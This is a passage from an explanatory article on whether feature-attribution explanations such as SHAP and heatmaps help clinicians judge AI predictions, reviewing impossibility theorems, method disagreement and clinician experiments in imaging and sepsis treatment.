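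In practice, the user may not know what cue to look for, and may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't expose the fault in that situation, but their results are less clear-cut. On untagged bone-age images, the faulty network's heatmaps were only weakly similar to the sound network's for three of the four methods (0.35 to 0.39). A hospital with one model couldn't see this difference, though, because it has no sound network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and argues that some may do so.

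Heatmaps sometimes expose a real shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that a network wrongly flagged for a collapsed lung, and all four attribution methods they applied highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the network had apparently learned to detect the treatment. A doctor who saw the tube highlighted would have good reason to reject the flag, but only experiments can show whether clinicians notice such things.

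For hate speech, the irrelevant cue is often the name of a group. A classifier might flag "A Muslim family moved in next door" only because hateful posts in its training data often mentioned Muslims. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions reveal this kind of bias. They used five language models, from the older BERT to Qwen3-8B, and 16 variants of attribution methods. They measured bias in each prediction by swapping the group for another and recording how much the model's probability changed. Then they checked whether the attribution to the group's name was larger when the swap changed the probability more.

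With the best methods, predictions tended to depend more on the word naming a group when that word's attribution was larger. In a test on 4,000 comments that mentioned race, the researchers split the predictions of the smaller Qwen3-4B model by the size of that attribution. Swapping the group changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 points in the lower half. The best methods either deleted the word and ran the model again, or used the size of the gradient and ignored its sign. Variants that relied on the sign did considerably worse. A method's faithfulness on standard measures did not determine how well it detected bias.

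Language models asked to judge the same predictions did worse. GPT-OSS-120B labeled 399 of the 4,000 predictions as biased, and the average swap effect was 4.4 points for those and 2.4 points for the rest. Qwen3-4B labeled 86 as biased, and those 86 were less biased than the rest.

So a moderator who sees "Muslim" highlighted in an innocuous post has reason to doubt the flag, if the platform uses one of the better attribution methods. The finding may not carry over to models that reason in text before they answer. Wang and colleagues excluded these models because their predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning, which highlighting words in the post would miss.

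### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered this problem. The researchers then applied six methods to the same predictions on four datasets covering reoffending, credit, news stories and photographs.

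The reoffending model had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked them in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on the news stories, where every word is an input. Most pairs gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

Some methods did agree on photographs divided into regions, where SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around the case, shared 95% of their top regions. But on individual pixels, the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, had almost no correlation (0.001). Agreement between medical heatmaps may be nearer the high end of this range. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 paper on finding tuberculosis in chest X-rays, reports that its two heatmap methods generally marked similar regions but occasionally diverged.

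Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a sepsis score rises with lactate up to a level of 4 and is flat after that. For a patient with a lactate of 6, the gradient is zero, since a slightly different lactate would not change the score. The SHAP value may be large, since the score is much higher than it would be with a typical lactate. A nurse who sees only the zero gradient would draw the opposite conclusion about lactate from a nurse who sees only the large SHAP value.

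Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The nurse usually doesn't face this choice, because the software shows only the output of the method its developer chose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be misleading.

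Even a single attribution method can rank inputs differently after a hospital retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Urea and creatinine, for example, are two blood tests of kidney function that usually rise together. One training run may produce a model that relies more on urea, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on creatinine. The ranking must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, unless it is left incomplete by treating the two tests as tied.

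For gradient-boosted trees, a popular type of model for patient records, the paper also calculates a theoretical ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the credit given to two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one of two nearly interchangeable tests would get about five times the credit of the other. A doctor should therefore not read much into urea being on the list when creatinine is not.

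### What an attribution can't reveal about the model

Suppose a doctor suspects that the lab slightly overestimated a patient's lactate. Would the true value bring the score down? It is tempting to read the answer off the SHAP bar, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has four conditions:

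- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score of a comparison group.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.
- The comparison group includes values outside the range of changes that the doctor is asking about.
- The model can take almost any shape, so its behaviour near this patient places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, and straight-line formulas do not.

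SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, take any rule for inferring the model's behaviour from the attribution, such as "a positive bar means that a lower lactate would lower the score". Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case rate of detecting the behaviour in models that have it, and specificity its worst-case rate of ruling it out in models that lack it. Then

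sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1.

The reason is easiest to see in a model whose only input is lactate. The patient's lactate is 3.0, and the comparison group is two people with lactates of 1 and 2. Completeness requires lactate's attribution to equal the patient's score minus the group's average score.

| | Scores of the comparison group | Score at 2.8 | Score at 3.0 (the patient) | Score at 3.2 | Attribution to lactate |
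|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% and 15% | 23% | 25% | 27% | 25 − 10 = **+15** |
| Model B | 5% and 15% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 25 − 10 = **+15** |
| Model C | 20% and 30% | 23% | 25% | 27% | 25 − 25 = **0** |

Lactate has the same attribution, +15, in models A and B, but a slightly lower lactate would reduce A's score and raise B's. Model C responds exactly as A does to small changes in this patient's values, but its attribution for lactate is zero. The attribution depends on how the patient compares with the group, so it doesn't answer the doctor's question.

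Model B is an odd sepsis model, and the theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For a family of very simple curves, they proved that the attribution would have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them medical, and tried to infer from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

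They suggest testing the model directly. To show the effect of a lower lactate, the software can replace the value, run the model again and display the new score. The result is exact, and checking one doubtful lab result takes one extra run. Vague questions can take many more. By their calculation, checking whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs. Few sepsis alerts would need that many, and a box where the doctor could type another lactate value would show its effect better than a bar chart.

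### Validation, interpretable models and the search for faults

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanations are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or protection from bias to decisions about individual patients. They would rather see hospitals validate models thoroughly by measuring how well the models perform on the patients they will be used for. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, similarly cautions against requiring after-the-fact explanations of models that nobody can interpret.

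Validation provides information that attributions can't. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model, they found that most flagged patients did not develop sepsis, which no list of reasons on a single alert could have revealed. But that result is an average, so a doctor whose patient takes steroids still doesn't know whether this alert is correct. A hospital could validate the model separately for patients on steroids, but as it added further conditions it would soon have too few patients to test on. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies to critics that explanation remains useful for keeping people in control of the software, which validation alone can't guarantee.

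The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts much of the criticism but argues that developers should build models people can interpret instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. MedicalPatchNet, by Wienholt and colleagues, is a recent attempt at such a model. It cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one independently, and averages the scores. The heatmap displays those same scores, so it accurately shows where the evidence came from.

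This reduced accuracy only slightly. A standard measure is the chance that a model gives a random patient with a finding a higher score than a random patient without it. Across ten findings, this was 90.7% for MedicalPatchNet and 90.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. The brightest point on MedicalPatchNet's map fell on the finding 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network, though the thought experiment about markers applies to this comparison too.

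The design did worse on pneumonia, and it can't combine evidence from distant parts of the image, as a doctor does when an enlarged heart and cloudy patches in both lungs together suggest congestion. The heatmap also shows only which square mattered, not what the network detected in it. The researchers trained two other interpretable designs on the same X-rays, and neither produced a usable classifier. Rudin's approach therefore works for some flags, but a hospital can't assume that an equally accurate interpretable model is available for every task.

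There is more agreement about using attributions to find faults before a model reaches the ward. Ghassemi supports this use. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. Unlike a nurse with one alert, developers can look at thousands of cases, remove a suspicious marker and run the model again, and retrain it if the suspicion proves right. Wang and colleagues retrained hate speech classifiers with a penalty on attributions to group names, which made the models fairer on several measures with little or no loss of accuracy. However, attributions were a poor guide to which of several models was fairest. Swapping the groups in a few hundred comments and measuring the effect directly was more reliable and often took fewer resources.

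Developers can miss faults too. In their study of planted cues, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who had not been warned about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever of three kinds of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the people using a method that tests for a named concept, such as stripes, rejected the models. The researchers advise developers who use heatmaps to start with a suspected cue, find images that contain it, and compute the attributions for the answer it would favour.

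## Experiments with clinicians reading medical images

Heatmaps can reveal that a model relies on a chest tube or a hospital's tag instead of the disease. Patients benefit only if the doctor notices the fault and rejects the flag. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians do this.

### A model that was biased on purpose

The trial was an online survey of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer meet the body's needs. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, lab results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. They assessed each disease separately,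 so every case produced three answers that could be right or wrong.

According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases had no AI input and were used to measure baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's ratings, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. In both groups, the ratings came from a standard model in three of the six AI cases and from a biased model in the other three.

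The biased models responded to something other than the disease. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients and whose heatmap highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these faults obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

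Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings alone | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
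| Biased model, ratings alone | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps may have recovered as much as 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points, or they may have made performance slightly worse. The trial makes it very unlikely that they recovered all 11.3 points.

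With the standard model, the heatmaps' advantage was only 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap heavily. There is also no sign that the heatmaps simply persuaded people, because that should have made the biased model more harmful.

The biased ratings mainly reduced specificity, the share of absent diseases that the clinicians correctly ruled out, which means they diagnosed more illnesses that the patients did not have. A false diagnosis of pneumonia, like a false sepsis alert, could lead to needless antibiotics.

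Fok and Weld doubted that explanations often reveal a model's mistakes. In this trial the heatmaps were designed to reveal the fault, and clinicians still followed the model. So even an explanation that exposes an error may not help a reader who can't interpret it. A doctor who sees a coloured rib has to work out that the model is estimating age, and has to know that a sound model's heatmap would look different. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Training might therefore improve the result, though the trial did not test that.

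The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and no real patient depended on their answers. They were also not radiologists, who might have found a highlighted rib more suspicious. But clinicians in a hospital are under more time pressure, and Rohan Khera and colleagues warned in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie that this would probably make them defer to a flawed model even more.

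Another remedy is to withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who worked without AI, with all of its predictions, or with potentially harmful predictions removed. Removing them reduced the overall damage from bad advice but led clinicians to miss more cases. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to remove, then added some errors to make the choice more realistic. A hospital would have to choose without knowing the diagnoses, so it might do worse.

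### Ten clinicians who reacted differently

People can respond to explanations in opposite ways, which an average can hide. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in the UK to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They first judged 65 images without AI. At least a day later, they estimated again with the model's prediction, given as a range of about two weeks. After at least another day, they also had explanations, which matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images from known stages of pregnancy.

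The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with predictions, then to 14.3 with explanations. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The second had a p-value of 0.6, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 60% of the time if explanations had no effect.

Six of the ten clinicians did better with explanations than with predictions alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. A rough calculation from the ten individual changes gives an interval for the average change that runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. Ten clinicians are too few to tell whether explanations help on average.

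Some of the variation reflects how closely each clinician followed the model, which alone had an average error of only 9.4 days. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after, and their error dropped by 7.1 days. For another, the share within the model's range fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Following the model doesn't explain all of the variation, because a third clinician's error also dropped by 7.1 days while the share of their estimates within the model's range rose only from 29% to 37%.

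The explanations had no significant effect on reliance or trust. The average weight of advice went from 0.65 to 0.71, and answers to the trust questions moved slightly towards distrust. Nicolson and colleagues judged whether reliance was appropriate by whether the model or the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of cases, which could also be chance. Only confidence clearly increased, though slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

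Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so they always saw the explanations the third time they did the task. Practice could have produced the last 1.4 days of improvement, the extra confidence, or both. Fatigue could also have hidden a benefit from the explanations. Randomly assigning clinicians to separate groups, one shown explanations and one shown only predictions, would solve this. Showing half of the clinicians the explanations before the stage with only predictions would only partly solve it, because they might remember the explanations.

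The task was also unfamiliar. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up its size on a growth chart, and they are not trained to judge age by eye. None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Deferring to the model was therefore sensible, and their difficulty with the explanations may be weak evidence of how a radiologist would use a heatmap for pneumonia.

Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. So a hospital couldn't use such information to decide who should see explanations, although it could let clinicians turn them off.

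### Experiments in which explanations raised accuracy

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) obtained a more favourable result in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 223 physicians in the United States and Canada a series of chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. For half of the cases, arrows pointed to the abnormality. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a radiologist had prepared all the advice and the arrows, so the arrows explained the case and not a model's reasoning.

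Emergency and internal medicine physicians were 5.7 percentage points more accurate with arrows. Radiologists were 3.4 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The arrows had little effect on confidence in either group.

The suggested diagnosis was always correct, however, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with it. The experiment therefore measured R in the accuracy formula, the rate of following right advice, but not W, the rate of following wrong advice. An arrow that made physicians accept all advice, right or wrong, would have produced perfect accuracy. Gaube and colleagues chose correct advice to test an ideal situation, and they acknowledge that physicians in their earlier experiment with the same materials often failed to reject wrong advice.

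Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions later used the same set of cases to compare local explanations, which concern one output, with global ones, which concern how the model works in general. The local explanation was a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. Radiologists produced both kinds of explanation. Each of the 220 physicians received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

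When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they made the right diagnosis only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays, which is not a clear difference. If both differences are accurate, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses as long as the advice is right more than a quarter of the time.

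The boxes seem to have worked partly by making people check less. Physicians accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers called this pattern "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind is better than the flag alone.

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions, abnormal spots that may be cancer, on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. The scores came from a real AI system and included its mistakes. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without lesions, was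 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the score and heatmap. The confidence interval for the improvement was 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

Because Senoner and colleagues also reported what radiologists did with right and wrong predictions, it is possible to calculate discernment.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions (R) | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Followed wrong predictions (W) | 42.3% | 49.2% |
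| Discernment (R − W), in points | 30.1 | 32.9 |

Radiologists with heatmaps followed the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Discernment rose by less than three points, so most of the benefit came from following a good model more often. The model's reported error rates imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 images. With the same changes in R and W, the heatmaps would reduce ordinary accuracy if the model were right less than about 42% of the time, as is the case for many sepsis alerts.

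Radiologists given the score alone and those given heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4%. All the improvement came from images without lesions, of which the score-only group correctly cleared about 68% and the heatmap group 77%. The model had not flagged most of those images. So the heatmaps mainly helped radiologists accept that an unflagged image was clear, and there is little sign that they helped anyone judge a flag.

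The same researchers ran a second experiment with 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards, and there the heatmaps did expose errors. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score, and they also followed correct predictions more often. The theory of verification may explain the contrast. Once a heatmap shows where to look, a factory worker can see at once whether a component is missing, but a radiologist still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

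### More confidence without clearly better diagnoses

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The system lists the features it has detected, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines each one on the photograph. Dermatologists supplied the terms for these features and marked the training images. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features of the cancer.

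In a study with 116 clinicians, balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% when an explanation was added. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant: 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. However, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, and both increases were statistically significant.

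The clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often, 79.5% of the time instead of 77.1%. When it was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, although that change could be due to chance. If the system was right about 80% of the time on these images, agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about two points. So there is no sign that the clinicians' trust increased more for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones.

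As in the ultrasound study, the explanations always came last, so repetition may have contributed to the clinicians' confidence. The same researchers later tracked clinicians' eye movements as they used such a system and concluded that the explanations did improve diagnosis (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*).

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, found that neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from heatmaps explaining an AI's predictions. The 35 participants, most of them still in training, graded brain tumours on up to 25 MRI scans. They judged each scan on their own, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a final time after seeing a heatmap. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5%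 with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 88.0%, so the surgeons had mostly reached its level by adopting its answers.

Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one that most accurately reflected the model. But even a faithful heatmap contained no clinical reasons that could help a surgeon tell a wrong prediction from a right one. The surgeons rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The heatmap for one correct prediction had an average rating of 3.1, and the heatmap for one wrong prediction had 6.7. Jin and colleagues selected these two cases to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

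*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, placed this study among the 15.7% of papers with a low risk of bias.

Differences in design account for some of the disagreement between these experiments.

| Experiment | Was there a flag-alone condition? | Was any advice wrong? | Effect of adding the explanation on accuracy | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
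| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes, a separate group | Yes, including deliberate bias | Small gains that may be chance | Not a main outcome |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Yes, an earlier stage | Yes, the model's own errors | Error 1.4 days lower, may be chance | Confidence up slightly, trust not clearly changed |
| Gaube and colleagues | Yes, for half of the cases | No | +5.7 points for non-radiologists, +3.4 for radiologists (may be chance) | Little change in confidence |
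| Johns Hopkins experiment | No | Yes, two cases in eight | Unknown | More "simple trust" with boxes than with typical X-rays, no clear difference in confidence |
| Senoner and colleagues | Yes, a separate group | Yes, the model's own errors | +4.7 points | Not a main outcome |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes, an earlier stage | Yes, the model's own errors | +0.9 points, may be chance | Both up |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes, an earlier step | Yes, the model's own errors | +0.8 points, may be chance | Not compared with flag alone |

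Among the studies in which some of the AI's advice was wrong, only Senoner and colleagues found that explanations clearly improved accuracy over the flag alone. They suggest that the heatmaps in Jabbour's trial helped less because the biased model had damaged participants' trust. That is plausible, but clinicians who use AI at work will also see wrong flags, and most of the sepsis alerts they see will be wrong.

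### Whether expertise helps

The experiments give some support to two plausible ideas. One is that specialists use explanations better because they know what a good reason looks like, and the other is that non-specialists gain more from explanations because they have more to learn.

Gaube and colleagues found a significant benefit only for physicians who were not radiologists. Their gain of 5.7 points was not far from the radiologists' 3.4, so the result doesn't establish that they benefited more. The radiologists also had less room to improve because they were already right on most cases. On the hardest case, the arrows appeared to help them considerably.

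Chanda and colleagues found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely did this had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

These results are compatible if people with different expertise use explanations differently. Someone who can't judge a reason can still be persuaded by it, and in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, anyone it persuaded got the right answer. A specialist can check the mole for the "white lines" an explanation mentions, but the same words may only confuse someone with little training. None of these experiments tested this account directly, and the correlation in the melanoma study was only 0.2.

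In the Johns Hopkins experiment, each diagnosis from the simulated AI came with a confidence level. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than typical X-rays did only if confidence was high, while for radiologists boxes had a clear advantage only if confidence was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed non-radiologists, and that radiologists were particularly sceptical of a typical X-ray shown with low confidence.

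Expertise may matter less when anyone can check the explanation. Senoner and colleagues repeated their circuit board task with people recruited online who had no experience inspecting the products. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7-point gain among factory workers.

### Right flags with unconvincing heatmaps

Most of this research is about clinicians who accept wrong flags, but an unconvincing explanation can also lead them to reject a correct one. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that eight radiologists had judged benign. Two weeks later, they saw the same case with an AI that correctly identified the tumour as malignant. Seven thought the AI's heatmap highlighted the wrong region. Seven also kept their original diagnosis, and one, a senior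 radiologist, changed to the correct one.

The researchers presented this as one of four controversial cases, so it doesn't show how often heatmaps have this effect. The study also had no group that saw only the AI's diagnosis, so it is uncertain how many radiologists would have changed their minds without the heatmap. But the case is a concrete example of a correct flag with a bad reason, which Fok and Weld described in theory.

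The system also used standard descriptions of each tumour, such as its shape and edges, and the radiologists could revise any they considered wrong. When the researchers ran the model again with the revised descriptions, some radiologists' changes improved its performance and others' worsened it, but most of the differences were not significant. A radiologist's disagreement with one of the model's reasons was therefore not a reliable sign that its diagnosis was wrong.

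More detailed displays may make particular errors easier to find. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessing how far a cancer had spread could use one display to check individual lesions, but it did not help them check how the model had combined those lesions into an overall stage.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several explanation formats by showing physicians one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each. Across all formats, about half of the physicians trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format was a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but 32% of the physicians' diagnoses with it were still false and another 20% were partly false.

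## Experiments with clinicians judging risk and choosing treatment

Researchers can usually check a doctor's reading of an X-ray against a later test or an expert panel's diagnosis. Risk estimates and doses are harder to check. Nobody knows exactly how much fluid a septic patient should have received, and whether one patient turns out to have cancer doesn't show whether 5% was the right estimate of their risk. Many experiments on these decisions therefore measure how far the advice moved the doctor, which shows reliance but not whether the doctor ended up closer to the truth. They are otherwise more like the sepsis alert than the imaging experiments are, because the explanation is usually a list of features from the patient's record.

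### Ordering blood before an operation

Before an operation, a doctor may order blood products in case the patient bleeds heavily. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had placed such orders before. They used three versions of a decision-support system. One showed only the model's result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added the chart and a clinical interpretation. The chart would show only a bar beside the haemoglobin value, while the interpretation might state that the patient is anaemic and that this operation often causes heavy bleeding.

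The clinicians worked through six written cases with each version, deciding before and after they saw the system's output. The researchers varied the order of the versions, so practice can't easily explain the differences between them, though it might in the ultrasound and melanoma studies.

The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted in full).

| Clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
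|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (the most senior) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Faculty gave the result alone the least weight of any group, but they gave the fullest version about as much weight as the residents did. If a faculty member had planned to order two units of blood and the model recommended four, these averages would mean a final order of about 2.7 units with the result alone and 3.5 units with the fullest version. The study included only 11 faculty members, though, and the differences among the nine fellows could be due to chance.

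In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave fairly high weight to an algorithm's estimate even though it came with no explanation. The average weight was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for another clinician's estimate.

The experiment compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the blood orders were right. The weight of 0.73 could have arisen because the clinical interpretation helped doctors recognize sound advice, or because it led them to order blood nobody needed. The clinical interpretation also never appeared without the SHAP chart, so it might have done just as well alone.

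The results for the 20 clinicians from surgical departments suggest that questionnaires can overstate how much explanations change decisions. Their average trust score was 23% higher with the fullest version than with the bare result, and their satisfaction rose even more. But their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the clinicians in the study, those who reported more trust did tend to accept more advice.

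### Fluids and drugs for septic patients

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that explanations gave AI recommendations no extra influence on doctors' prescriptions. Their study involved 86 intensive care doctors and a system called the AI Clinician, which suggests hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

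The system sorts patients with sepsis into 750 groups by their readings. It learned which doses to suggest for each group from the records of 17,083 past patients. Its explanation lists the five readings on which the patient is closest to the group's average. This gives the doctor little reason for the dose, because it explains why the patient belongs in the group but not why patients in that group should receive the suggested amount of fluid.

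Each doctor used a computer to choose doses for 16 patients, the first four as practice. Depending on the case, the doctor saw the patient's data alone, a chart of what other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with the explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses.

| Information added to the patient's data | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
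|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (may be chance) | 0.04 (may be chance) |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestion clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no further effect. They took 79 seconds per case without the explanation and 83 seconds with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The suggestion alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. Doctors facing one demanding case after another may have settled early on a rule of thumb about whether to use the explanations. Several doctors also commented that the listed variables made little physiological sense. That complaint is hard for designers to address, because a model may be valuable when it has found a pattern that doctors don't recognise, and its reasons will then look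 odd to them.

The results may also differ from those of the blood experiment partly because of how the studies measured decisions. Clinicians ordering blood recorded a first decision, so researchers could see whether each person moved towards the advice. The intensive care doctors gave only one answer per case, and the main comparison counted a change of 50 ml the same in either direction, which makes small effects easier to miss.

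Neither measure shows whether patients would have fared better. The researchers chose sepsis treatment partly because it has no agreed best dose, and in some of their cases the AI recommended a different dose from the one doctors had prescribed. A doctor whose dose stayed far from the AI's in such a case may have been stubborn, but may also have been right.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

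The same team then ran an experiment that included AI advice doctors ought to reject. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor showing its vital signs and a paper chart. An experimenter playing the nurse asked each doctor for the next hour's doses. A large screen showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could then change the prescription.

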